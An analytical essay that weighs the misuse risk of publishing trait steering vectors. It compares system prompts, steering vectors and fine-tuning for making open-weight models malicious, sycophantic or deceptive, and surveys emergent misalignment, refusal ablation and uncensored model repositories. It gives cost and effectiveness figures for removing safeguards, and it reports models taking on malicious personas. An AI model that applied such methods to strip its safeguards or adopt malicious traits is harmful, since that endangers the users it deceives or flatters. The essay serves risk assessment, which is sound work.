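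Removing safeguards hardly changed the Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. But it raised compliance with the dangerous requests from below 5 per cent for most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent for the altered ones.

The gap widened with size, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 4 to 90 per cent in both the smallest and the largest model. The small model's score then rises from 0.55 × 0.04, or about 0.02, to 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50. The large model's score rises from about 0.03 to about 0.77. The large model looks almost as safe as the small one until the safeguards are removed, when its greater knowledge gives it a higher score.

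When developers release stronger models, they also raise the baseline against which a published vector is judged, even if nobody invents a cheaper method, because a misuser who gets no better at fine-tuning still ends up with a more dangerous model. But the measured models date from 2024 and had fairly simple safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the product they calculate may overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

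They found a loss of answer quality that earlier studies had missed. When the fine-tuned Llama models answered harmless trivia questions, another language model typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning. The loss was smaller in larger models. It did not appear in multiple-choice scores, which Lermen and colleagues and Volkov also used as their main evidence that their altered models had kept their abilities. Izawa and colleagues found that knowledge scores also fail to show the loss of quality from steering.

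Dombrowski and colleagues also tested refusal ablation, which removes refusals without training. It finds a direction in the activations associated with refusing and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. In their tests, this left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged. A misuser who only wants compliance may therefore have an option that is cheaper than fine-tuning and does less damage to the model. Refusal ablation offers nothing comparable to someone who wants a malicious chatbot.

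### Fine-tuning can also instil malice

The best-studied evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's character is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They trained models to write code with security flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to code, and some of the answers were malicious.

OpenAI extended the experiment to other subjects by training separate copies of GPT-4o to give wrong answers, each in one narrow field such as law or car maintenance. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects and used a second language model to judge what percentage of the answers were misaligned. Training on wrong answers in any one of many fields produced misalignment, but training on correct answers in the same fields did not, so further training alone does not explain the misalignment.

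The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. OpenAI's researchers gave o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, high scores for incorrect information or insecure code. The trained model sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a "bad boy persona" instead of as ChatGPT. Misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. This hints that a misuser might more easily give a model a malicious character once its refusals are gone. But a model that never had safeguards may differ from one that has lost them, and the comparison covered only o3-mini.

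*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a larger open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Dishonesty increased less. On MASK, a test of whether models are honest, the share of honest answers fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Fine-tuning that makes a model generally malicious won't necessarily make it equally effective at deceiving, so it may be a weaker substitute for a published deception vector than for a published malice vector.

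Emergent misalignment is also hard for a misuser to control. In the Llama experiment, nearly 60 per cent of the answers were not misaligned, which might be tolerable in a chatbot that posts abuse but not in one that has to keep up a fraud. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads widely but unevenly across questions. The model's activations on a question before harmful training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the original model, not from the training examples the misuser chooses.

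Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, but they found no strong example. Although the result concerns one narrow fine-tune, it suggests that the broader misalignment isn't simply caused by careless training.

A misuser who wants a sycophantic or threatening chatbot can train it on examples of sycophancy or threats instead of relying on this kind of spillover, using the same LoRA technique that removes refusals. Emergent misalignment shows that changing a model's character need not be difficult, since it can happen as a side effect. It is weaker evidence of how steady and convincing a deliberately trained character would be, which a misuser would need to know to compare fine-tuning with a published vector.

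Some people may not need to train anything. Turner and colleagues released open-weight models for studying emergent misalignment, and OpenAI refers other researchers to them in its account of its own experiments. So in 2025 people could already download models with a general malicious tendency, along with far more models that don't refuse harmful requests. A malice vector for one of the models that Turner and colleagues started from would save a misuser little work. Their collection has no ready substitute for a sycophancy vector, or for a vector made for a model that nobody has misaligned yet.

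### Compliance without malice

A model that has been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests may otherwise behave much as it did before. Lermen and colleagues published a reply in which their fine-tuned Llama 2 helped a user who wanted to manipulate a partner into staying. The reply called manipulation "a complex and often unethical practice" before giving the advice. The advice could harm the partner, but the model wasn't hostile or deceptive towards the user.

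The refusal studies by Qi and colleagues, Lermen and colleagues, Volkov, and Dombrowski and colleagues asked models for harmful help and measured whether they gave it. They did not measure how often an altered model would insult, flatter or mislead a user who had asked an innocent question. The low cost of fine-tuning they report is therefore relevant to the risk of publishing a trait vector mainly if the altered model will also play a malicious character when instructed to.

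The Kimi evaluation provides some indirect evidence that certain open-weight models will behave maliciously when instructed to. According to Clark, automated tests of the released K2.5, with its safeguards still in place, found that it was much more sycophantic than two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and considerably more likely to follow harmful system prompts. A misuser could presumably get some malicious behaviour out of it by instruction alone, and removing the refusals might make that easier. But the tests compare models with one another, and scoring higher than two cautious models doesn't mean that K2.5 would keep up a malicious character through a long conversation.

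### Experts set the prices

The lowest cost figures also come from experienced people. Volkov's 45-minute run followed two earlier projects on removing safeguards, and its price excludes the work on those projects. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 took about ten hours of an expert's time. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that labour would cost $1,000, twice the maximum computing bill. An amateur might need much longer or fail, but none of these studies measured how long an amateur would take.

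Existing tools replace some of the skill that harmful fine-tuning requires. Qi and colleagues needed little engineering to alter GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI's service ran the training and let them adjust only one setting. The Safety Gap Toolkit, which is public, automatically searches for training settings that work. Its developers added the search because earlier work had shown that small differences in settings can determine whether an attempt to remove safeguards succeeds.

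Hardware still limits what a non-specialist can do with the largest models. Even with eight high-end GPUs, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their toolkit to remove the safeguards of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so they had to write a separate procedure for a compressed copy. A person with one rented GPU could alter a 70-billion-parameter model but would need more hardware, or more technical skill, for the strongest open-weight models.

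In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, 60 fine-tune a model themselves and 40 fail. The researcher can't estimate those two numbers from the price of computing alone. Few people would fail because they lacked $2.50. More might fail because they can't assemble suitable examples, get the software to run or recognise when training has damaged the model. Those obstacles could be greater for a trait than for refusals, since the examples have to show one consistent character across many kinds of conversation.

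## How strongly each method produces malice, sycophancy or deception

A published malice vector is of little use to someone misusing a model if a system prompt already makes the model just as malicious. In most direct comparisons, a prompt produces harmful traits at least as strongly as a standard vector (one made by subtracting average activations), and the prompted replies are far more coherent. Some vectors made with more elaborate methods match or slightly beat a prompt, and in one experiment steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did.

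### Prompts and vectors at equal coherence

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompts with steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Some were harmless, such as talking like a pirate or Marie Curie. One group covered misalignment, including sycophancy, deception, manipulation and making things up. The prompts were one-line instructions to play a role. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

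In the misalignment group, steering and prompting produced the trait about equally strongly, with average trait scores of 71.3 and 69.4. Steering did much worse with characters that depend on knowledge, scoring 51.4 for public figures against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply the facts a role requires. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to pose as an employee of a particular bank would probably still need a prompt.

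The near-tie on misalignment is less impressive given that steered replies were less coherent, averaging 49.3 for coherence across all 50 behaviours, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance averaged 44.0 for steered replies and at least 78.6 for prompted ones, because the steered model often displayed the trait without answering the question. Bas and Novak don't give separate coherence figures for the misalignment group. They also describe fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

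A fairer test compares the methods at the same level of coherence. Suppose a strongly steered model scores 75 for malice but rambles, while a prompted one scores 70 and stays coherent. Lowering the steering strength until the steered replies are equally coherent might reduce the malice score to 30. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) makes this adjustment for three traits, labelled evil, sycophantic and hallucinating, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average score across the three traits, out of 100, at the coherence of the prompted replies.

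| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Standard trait vector | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Best trained method at one layer | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained method at all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The standard vector scored about a third as high as the prompt in the two Llama models and about half as high in Qwen. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted less coherent replies, with a coherence score of 80, the vector's score rose to 46.1 and 49.8 in the Llama models and 74.8 in Qwen. The Qwen score was slightly above the prompt's, though the prompt's replies were more coherent. A misuser who accepts less coherent text therefore loses less by using a vector, at least in some models.

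The prompts produced the traits strongly in all three models, which were ordinary public releases with their safeguards in place. This is partial evidence that a model will take on a malicious character when instructed to, though these models were small and their replies were short.

To find out why the standard vector performed worse, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much a prompt changes the activations at each token. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For sycophancy, it was largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become either flattering or neutral. A standard vector pushes the activations equally hard at every token, including many where the push may only damage the prose. The trained method learns from the model's own prompted replies which direction to push in and how hard to push at each token.

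The trained all-layer method beat the prompt by about one point in the Llama models and by 12 in Qwen. A simpler version, which applied one trained vector per layer at a constant strength, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6, beating the prompt in two of the three models. That version is an ordinary set of vectors that software could apply like any other. The strength of the file a researcher publishes therefore depends on how she made it. A vector made by subtraction is probably weaker than a sentence of instructions, but a trained set may be as strong as a good prompt or stronger. However, training requires replies that show the trait, so the trained version has the same limitation as the standard procedure when a model refuses to play the role.

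### Emotions, ordinary concepts and combined methods

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods, but for emotions and ordinary personality traits rather than harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompt produced the intended emotion in 87.3 per cent of open-ended replies, compared with 74.6 per cent for the best vector that kept the text readable and 73.5 per cent for the best fine-tune. A stronger vector reached 92.4 per cent, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale and coherence from 4.7 to 1.7. Three other models, one with 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. Human raters ranked the methods in much the same order as the language model that did most of the scoring.

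Vectors did control intensity better than prompts in these tests. Raising the steering strength made the emotion steadily more intense, whereas words such as "slightly" or "intensely" in a prompt gave only partial control. This might matter to someone who wants a chatbot to flatter people subtly enough that they don't notice, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test flattery.

Heyman and Vandeputte also compare all three methods on 500 ordinary concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models, using their own scores and some from earlier research. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance. In the larger model, prompting scored 1.075, LoRA fine-tuning 0.602, the standard vector 0.322 and the trained all-layer method 1.120. In the smaller model the scores, in the same order, were 0.731, 0.641, 0.178 and 0.871, and an improved form of LoRA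 reached 0.793, slightly better than prompting. Each concept came with only 72 training examples, so fine-tuning might score higher for a misuser who had more.

People who misuse models can also combine the methods. Heyman and Vandeputte tested prompts together with vectors on instructions about formatting and language. In Mistral 7B, adding a trained one-layer intervention to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but coherence fell by six points. In Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. If harmful traits respond in the same way, a published vector could make a malicious system prompt more effective, which would violate Williams and colleagues' condition that combining two dangerous tools adds nothing.

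### Malice in the Dark Triad experiment

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied malicious behaviour in more detail and in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They tried to give it the three related traits psychologists call the "Dark Triad": narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). They steered with three sparse autoencoder features related to manipulation and to disregard for rules and consequences. They found these features by comparing the model's activations when it answered as an unscrupulous person and as a kind one.

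Berg and Lulla's main test had 12 short scenarios, including one where the model could claim credit for its team's work and one where it could report a colleague's mistake to get ahead. The model answered each with a number from 1 to 5, and they scored the answers so that 5 was always the darkest choice. They ran the test five times under each condition.

| Condition | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|
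| Unaltered model | 1.38 |
| Weaker steering | 1.60 |
| Stronger steering | 2.15 |
| System prompt asking for a Machiavellian character | 4.83 |

Stronger steering raised the average by 0.77 points, while the system prompt raised it by 3.45. The steered model remained below the midpoint of the scale, and the prompted one was close to the top. Berg and Lulla could not close the gap by steering harder, because when they added two more features, the model failed to give a usable answer to nine of the 12 scenarios.

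Some answers changed much more than the average. Steering moved the model's answers on claiming credit and reporting the colleague from 2 to 4, and its answer on retaliating against a public insult from 2 to 3.4. Steering also raised its callousness score on a separate questionnaire from 1.77 to 3.73, while the prompt raised that score to the maximum of 5. Steering clearly had an effect, but prompting was a more effective way to make this model ruthless.

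The statistics in the paper give a different impression. Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for steering, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Their measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results within each group vary:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s

Here M₁ is 2.15, M₀ is 1.38, and s is about 0.073, so d is between 10 and 11. It is this large because s is tiny: the same model answered the same 12 questions five times, with little randomness in its word choice, and gave nearly the same answers each time. If the five averages had typically varied by a whole point, the same shift of 0.77 would have given a d of 0.77. For the system prompt, d was about 107, although a score on this scale can't rise by more than 4 points.

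A large d therefore means only that the shift was easy to reproduce with these questions and this model. The change in behaviour may still be small, and it may not be the same in other scenarios or models. The move from 1.38 to 2.15 is more informative for a misuser.

On one measure, steering had a stronger effect than prompting. Berg and Lulla gave the model ten moral dilemmas in which causing harm would bring little benefit, repeated the test five times, and counted any answer of 4 or 5 as an endorsement of harm. The unaltered model endorsed harm in 20 per cent of its answers, the prompted model in 40 per cent and the steered model in 48 per cent. The difference between steering and prompting was four answers out of 50 (24 against 20).

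The other conditions make that difference even harder to interpret. When Berg and Lulla reversed the steering, which should have made the model kinder, endorsement of harm also rose to 40 per cent. Three different features, chosen only because their labels matched the Dark Triad, raised it to 46 per cent without making the model's choices in the 12 scenarios any darker. Because endorsement rose under all of these changes, part of the increase may come from disrupting the model rather than making it malicious. All of the steered model's endorsements scored 4, the lowest score that counted. In ten further dilemmas, where causing harm would do more good, the steered and prompted models both endorsed harm in half of their answers.

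Prompting, then, produces the most malice in models that accept the role. Similarly, Bas and Novak found that psychopathy in Llama was weaker under steering than under prompting. Fine-tuning is harder to compare because the misaligned fine-tune of Llama-3.3-70B described earlier answered different questions from those in the Dark Triad experiment, and its score measures something different.

### When steering beat fine-tuning

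*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* provides the strongest evidence that a vector can produce more harmful behavior than a harmful fine-tune. The researchers fine-tuned six models to write insecure code, computed a vector from each fine-tuned model, and added it to the activations of the original. They then gave the fine-tuned and steered models harmful requests from two standard collections, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer with a coherence score above 50 out of 100.

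| Model | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.81 | 23.32 | 28.67 | 35.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.42 | 19.81 | 26.33 | 39.67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.50 | 18.21 | 21.67 | 27.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.73 | 57.51 | 32.67 | 62.00 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.92 | 11.18 | 6.67 | 15.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.64 | 20.45 | 8.00 | 34.00 |

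The steered models gave more coherent harmful answers than the fine-tuned models in all 12 comparisons. The original models gave such answers to less than 5 per cent of the requests. Because they were trained on code, the fine-tuned models also tended to include irrelevant programming talk in their answers, and the steered models did this less. The researchers judged from examples that the steered answers were more usable, and found cases where the steered model answered a request that the fine-tuned model refused.

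Some of the gaps between steering and fine-tuning are small. For Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the counts were 73 answers out of 313 with steering and 62 with fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test of the same model in the same study, apparently with the same layers and strength, the steered figure was 33.55 per cent instead of 23.32, a larger gap than the one between the two methods. Chance can't explain the results for Llama3.1-8B, where fine-tuning had hardly any effect and steering had a substantial one.

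A vector computed from a fine-tuned model can have a stronger effect than the fine-tuning itself. A likely reason is that the vector records the average shift that the training caused, and whoever applies it can multiply that shift beyond its original size. Multiplying it too far makes the replies incoherent. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.32 per cent at the lowest strength to 37.38 per cent, then fell to zero at the highest, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent. The share also varied between 0.32 and 33.55 per cent depending on the choice of layers. A vector published without its strength and layer settings could therefore seem almost useless to someone who didn't know how to look for them.

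Computing this vector requires a harmful fine-tuned model, so steering doesn't replace fine-tuning for someone who has only the original model. Once the vector is published, anyone who downloads it gets part of the fine-tune's effect, or an exaggerated form of it, without doing any training.

The comparison also understates what fine-tuning can do, because these models were trained to write insecure code, and any willingness to answer other harmful requests was a side effect. Someone who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests would train it to do that directly, as Lermen and colleagues did. Their fine-tune was evidently far more effective at removing safeguards than training on insecure code, though the results aren't strictly comparable because they counted refusals rather than coherent harmful answers.

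A vector can exaggerate one effect of fine-tuning and miss another. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, and the resulting model gave coherent harmful answers to 9.90 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.00 per cent of the HEx-PHI ones. The vector they computed from that model produced no such answers on either set. Both sets measure compliance with harmful requests, not malice towards the user.

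### Sycophancy

Prompts also appear to be the stronger method for sycophancy, but the evidence is less specific. At equal coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt scored two to three times as high as the standard vector, averaged across all three traits. Bas and Novak list sycophancy among the traits that steering raised most over prompting. However, they highlight it when comparing a steered Llama with GPT-4, a different model that may have followed the instruction to flatter less readily. They also did not hold coherence constant.

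A sycophantic model may flatter a user, agree with the user's opinion, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and a vector for one of these behaviours may not produce the others. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable steering direction for abandoning correct answers in the two models it covers. This doesn't rule out such a direction in other models, but a vector labelled "sycophancy" may still produce only some of these behaviours.

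The harm also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In one of Heyman and Vandeputte's examples, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and a model instructed to be sycophantic praises the user's courage and self-awareness. A scorer would rightly mark this as sycophantic, but it probably wouldn't hurt anybody. The same tone could be dangerous if a user described a plan to stop taking essential medicine. A model might flatter the first user but not the second, and an average score over everyday opinions would not reveal the difference.

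None of these comparisons includes a model deliberately fine-tuned to be sycophantic. However, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic with a training update, and the model remained fluent enough for public use. This suggests that fine-tuning can produce the trait without the loss of coherence that strong steering causes.

### Deceptiveness

In the Dark Triad experiment, steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive. Two of the 12 scenarios were about deception, one involving letting a colleague take the blame for something and the other hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The model scored 1.00 on both, before and after steering. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have reduced the model's tendency to deceive people more thoroughly than its tendency to exploit them, but they did not test this explanation.

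Berg and Lulla also had the model play a game in which it was given the payoffs of two options and recommended one to a player who trusted it. Its answers were identical in every condition, including under the system prompt that had made it ruthless in the scenarios. The game may be a poor test of lying, because the model kept recommending the same option when they swapped the payoffs. When they let it explain its choice, it claimed that the option was better for itself even in rounds where both options paid it the same.

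The scenario scores are more useful. With ten scenarios at 5 and the two deception ones still at 1, the prompted model's average could not have exceeded 4.33:

(10 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 12 ≈ 4.33

Its actual average was 4.83. If it answered all 12, the prompt must have raised both deception scores to at least 3. The model would therefore choose deception, on paper, when told to be Machiavellian, but the three steering features did not have the same effect.

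None of those three features was a deception vector, so their failure is only weak evidence about a vector made to produce deception. Other evidence suggests that such vectors can work. Bas and Novak name deception among the most steerable of their 50 behaviours, though they give no separate score for it. They also cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who controlled honesty through directions in a model's activations. It is still unclear whether a deception vector can make a model deceive people skilfully, and the Dark Triad result is not a good reason to think the researcher's vector would be harmless.

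Making things up is closely related to deception, and Bas and Novak report that steering raised this trait by more than 60 points over prompting. A user who acts on an invented fact may suffer as much as one who believes a deliberate lie. But a fraudster needs the model to choose falsehoods that serve a purpose and to keep them consistent, and a vector that only makes the model unreliable doesn't give it that skill.

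Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data made it only modestly less honest, but that training was not aimed at deception, so deliberate training might reduce its honesty further. On current evidence, instructing a model to deceive is the most reliable of the three methods for getting deceptive answers, provided the model will follow the instruction.

### Test scores and harm to real people

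All these scores come from written tests, and a model's answers to a questionnaire can be a poor guide even to its other written behaviour. When Berg and Lulla steered with the features they had chosen by label, the model's self-reported score on a standard Dark Triad questionnaire rose from 2.56 to 2.96 out of 5, but its choices in the scenarios became no darker. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would have overestimated the danger of publishing those features.

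Questionnaires can also understate an effect. One vector tested by Banayeeanzade and colleagues produced the intended emotion in 72.7 per cent of Llama's open-ended replies, but in only 1.7 per cent of its answers to multiple-choice questions about how it felt. For models fine-tuned to be extraverted, a multiple-choice personality test overstated the effect. The models did well on the test but much less well when responding to realistic situations in their own words.

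*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people without being told to, a behaviour that comes closer to harming someone. Steering with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination gave models the expected traits but did not consistently make them attempt more persuasion. When the researchers steered at every layer, none of the models attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics. Fine-tuning a model on replies from an evil character did lead to harmful persuasion.

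That difference affects how much harm each misuser could cause, which is hᵢ in the formula for marginal risk. A chatbot that sounds cruel may upset its users, but one that tries to change their decisions could do them more serious damage. None of these experiments measured whether a real person lost money, followed dangerous advice or became dependent on a chatbot. The researcher therefore can't infer from a malice score of 90 how much harm a misuser would do, or even that it would be greater than with a score of 60.

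The tests also relied mostly on single replies, which may favour prompts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite earlier research in which models failed to keep a stable personality as conversations went on. Software can add a vector at every token, however long the conversation lasts. If a prompted character fades over a long conversation and a steered one does not, a vector that looks weaker in a short test could be more useful to someone running a long fraud.

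## Cost, skill and ready-made files

A vector that kept a chatbot in character through a long fraud would help only a fraudster who could get it working. Writing a system prompt takes less money and skill than any other way of making a chatbot malicious, including downloading a vector, computing one or fine-tuning an open-weight model. It also works on models that the fraudster can only exchange text with.

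### What four people would need

The table compares what four people would each need, besides the model, to build a malicious chatbot on the same open-weight model. The model has about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The processor time for computing a vector comes from Zeng and colleagues' search for a good layer and strength. The fine-tuning time comes from Volkov's removal of refusals from a larger model. The other times are rough estimates.

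| What the person does | Processor time | The person's own time | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a system prompt | None | Minutes | How to describe the character |
| Downloads a vector | None | Under an hour, if the file comes with settings | How to run the model in software that can add vectors, and which model the file fits |
| Computes a vector | 3 to 13 hours | About a day | How to carry out the procedure and judge the result |
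| Fine-tunes the model | Under an hour | Hours to days, mostly spent on examples | How to assemble examples, train the model and recognise damage |

Using a downloaded vector takes more equipment and knowledge than writing a prompt. Free programs for running models at home can already load such a file, so a hobbyist who uses them could do it. Someone who has only used a chatbot on a website would have much more to learn.

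Vectors do not clearly cost less in computing than fine-tunes. Volkov paid roughly $3 an hour for a rented processor. At that rate, Zeng and colleagues' search would cost about $9 to $39 per trait, compared with under $2.50 for Volkov's fine-tune. The gap could be smaller in practice, because a less demanding person could stop the search at the first setting that worked, and someone training a new character might need several attempts. Either way, a ready-made vector for a small model saves its user tens of dollars at most. Not needing to know how to make one may matter more, especially to people who can install software but would struggle to run the search themselves.

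### A very large model costs more to run than to alter

One practitioner spent about $650 computing vectors for Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and estimated that repeating the work would cost at most $150. Removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning cost under $500, which is the same order of magnitude.

Running such a model soon costs far more than either. At the lowest precision Lermen and colleagues mention, a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 an hour per processor, that costs $21 an hour, or about $15,000 a month for a chatbot that is always available. A ready-made vector might save its user $150, which would pay for about seven hours of running the model.

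Steering and fine-tuning hardly affect this running cost, since adding a vector takes very little computation and an operator can merge a LoRA add-on into the weights. A prompt writer can avoid the hardware by paying a hosting company for access. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that rents out large models with their refusals already removed.

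Anyone who can afford to run a trillion-parameter model can also afford to make a steering vector for it. Running a small model and making a vector for it both cost almost nothing. If publishing a vector leads more people to misuse models, it will mostly be because it saves them the effort of learning how to make one and then making it.

### Trait vectors already online

Someone has already posted vectors like the researcher's malice vector. In August and September 2024, a Hugging Face user posted trait vectors for more than 60 open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which many of the experiments described earlier also used. The traits include the "dark tetrad" (the Dark Triad plus sadism), nihilism, and several features of prose style, such as plain or ornate language.

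The vectors' stated purpose is creative writing. A novelist might want a convincingly cruel villain from a model that tends to make every character kind. The prompts used to compute the vectors describe different kinds of author. For the sadism vector, they contrast an author of stories about cruelty with an author of stories about compassion, so a model steered with it may write crueller fiction without becoming cruel to the user. However, at least one of the 60 models had already been altered to remove its safeguards, so since 2024 people have been able to combine steering with safeguard removal.

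In 2026 another user, gghfez, published a similar set for Kimi K2.6, *Kimi-K2.6-control-vectors*, also intended for creative writing and based on the earlier method. gghfez had released vectors for narcissism and nihilism and listed one for Machiavellianism as "coming soon". The sociopathy and sadism vectors were delayed because they had failed tests. gghfez does not explain the tests, so the vectors may have been too weak, damaged the prose or failed for some other reason.

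The failures still weaken the claim that anyone can recompute a withheld vector, because an experienced hobbyist with a working method could not at first produce two of the nastiest traits in a recent model. Publishing a working sadism vector for Kimi K2.6 would give people something they could not easily get by repeating the standard steps, while another dark-tetrad vector for Llama 3.1 8B would add much less.

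The fiction label also doesn't guarantee that a vector affects only fiction. With the nihilism vector, a request for a short story about a cat produced a bleak account of an animal living in a museum. But gghfez notes that the vectors can also change a model's code, such as its choice of colours for a user interface. The cat story doesn't show whether the vectors change how the model treats someone who asks for advice.

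The Kimi repository had 454 downloads in one month of 2026. That figure combines downloads of the narcissism vector with those of every other file, including the one for better storytelling. It may also include repeated or automated downloads. Neither set includes a vector for sycophancy, which might be the most harmful trait in a chatbot with many ordinary users.

### Why people download what they could make

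If ready-made files add nothing when people can easily make their own, those people should have little use for them. Image models provide a large test of this. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines files that adapt an image model to depict a particular real person. Most are LoRA add-ons. Tutorials advertise that making one from a few photographs takes as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

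On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 such files, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. That is an average of about 430 downloads per file and more than 5,000 per uploader. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the files, and almost half of those users had uploaded just one. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, since the uploaders had received only about $1,500 in tips in total.

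Some downloaders could have trained their own file, and some may have collected dozens out of curiosity, so a download does not prove that the person would otherwise have gone without. But if each download replaced a 15-minute training run, the downloaders together avoided about 3.7 million hours of training. It is hard to believe that they would have done all of it themselves. Having to follow a tutorial and spend 15 minutes on training would probably have deterred many of them.

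Altered language models are also popular. ThreatDown, a security company, identified 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as free of safeguards, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. In late September 2026, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising such models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

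The counts differ partly because researchers define the category differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, including some that never had safeguards. One of these, the original Mistral 7B, had over 19 million downloads, and many of the people who downloaded it presumably wanted it for ordinary purposes. Download totals for this category are therefore a poor measure of how many people want a model that will help with harm.

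10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that between January 2024 and early March 2026, people posted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The compressed copies are easier to run at home. The totals are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

Researchers had described refusal ablation, a technique closely related to steering, by 2024, but for more than a year afterward, removing safeguards still required a working knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025, someone released a free tool that reduced the job to a single command. After its release, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 to about 338 a month, and the number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

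This is probably the closest precedent for a trait vector. The research was already public, but hundreds of people started only after someone packaged it. Skilled readers could recompute a withheld vector from the published method, but this case suggests that many others would not try until someone made it easy.

People also seem to use altered models more when they are easier to install. 10a Labs counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the new tool existed, while a service that installs compressed models with one command was maturing. About 43 per cent of the applications mention that service in their instructions, and 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. General interest in AI was also growing,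 so convenience may not explain the whole rise.

How a researcher publishes a vector could therefore affect its risk as much as whether she publishes it. If she prints it as a table of numbers in an appendix, with no recommended strength, people would have to do some work before they could use it. If she releases the same numbers in a file that popular software loads directly, with the strength already chosen, the vector would be more like the deepfake files.

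### Where the deepfake comparison fails

A system prompt can often replace a trait vector, which is the main difference between trait vectors and other ready-made files. No description will make an image model produce an accurate likeness of someone it has never seen, so a file that adds the likeness gives users an ability they can't get by prompting. Altered language models are a similar case, because prompting tricks remove refusals less reliably than fine-tuning or ablation. For malice or sycophancy, a sentence of instructions often works better than a standard vector, so someone who cares most about convenience will probably use a prompt.

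The comparison fits better for vectors that no prompt can match. This can happen because the model refuses to play the role when prompted, or because the vectors produce the trait more strongly than a prompt does, as some of Heyman and Vandeputte's trained sets do.

One download of a file for making deepfakes may be more dangerous on average than one download of a malice vector. A single forged sexual image can hurt the person it depicts as soon as somebody shares it, whereas a malicious chatbot harms only people who talk to it or read what it writes, so its operator has to find victims.

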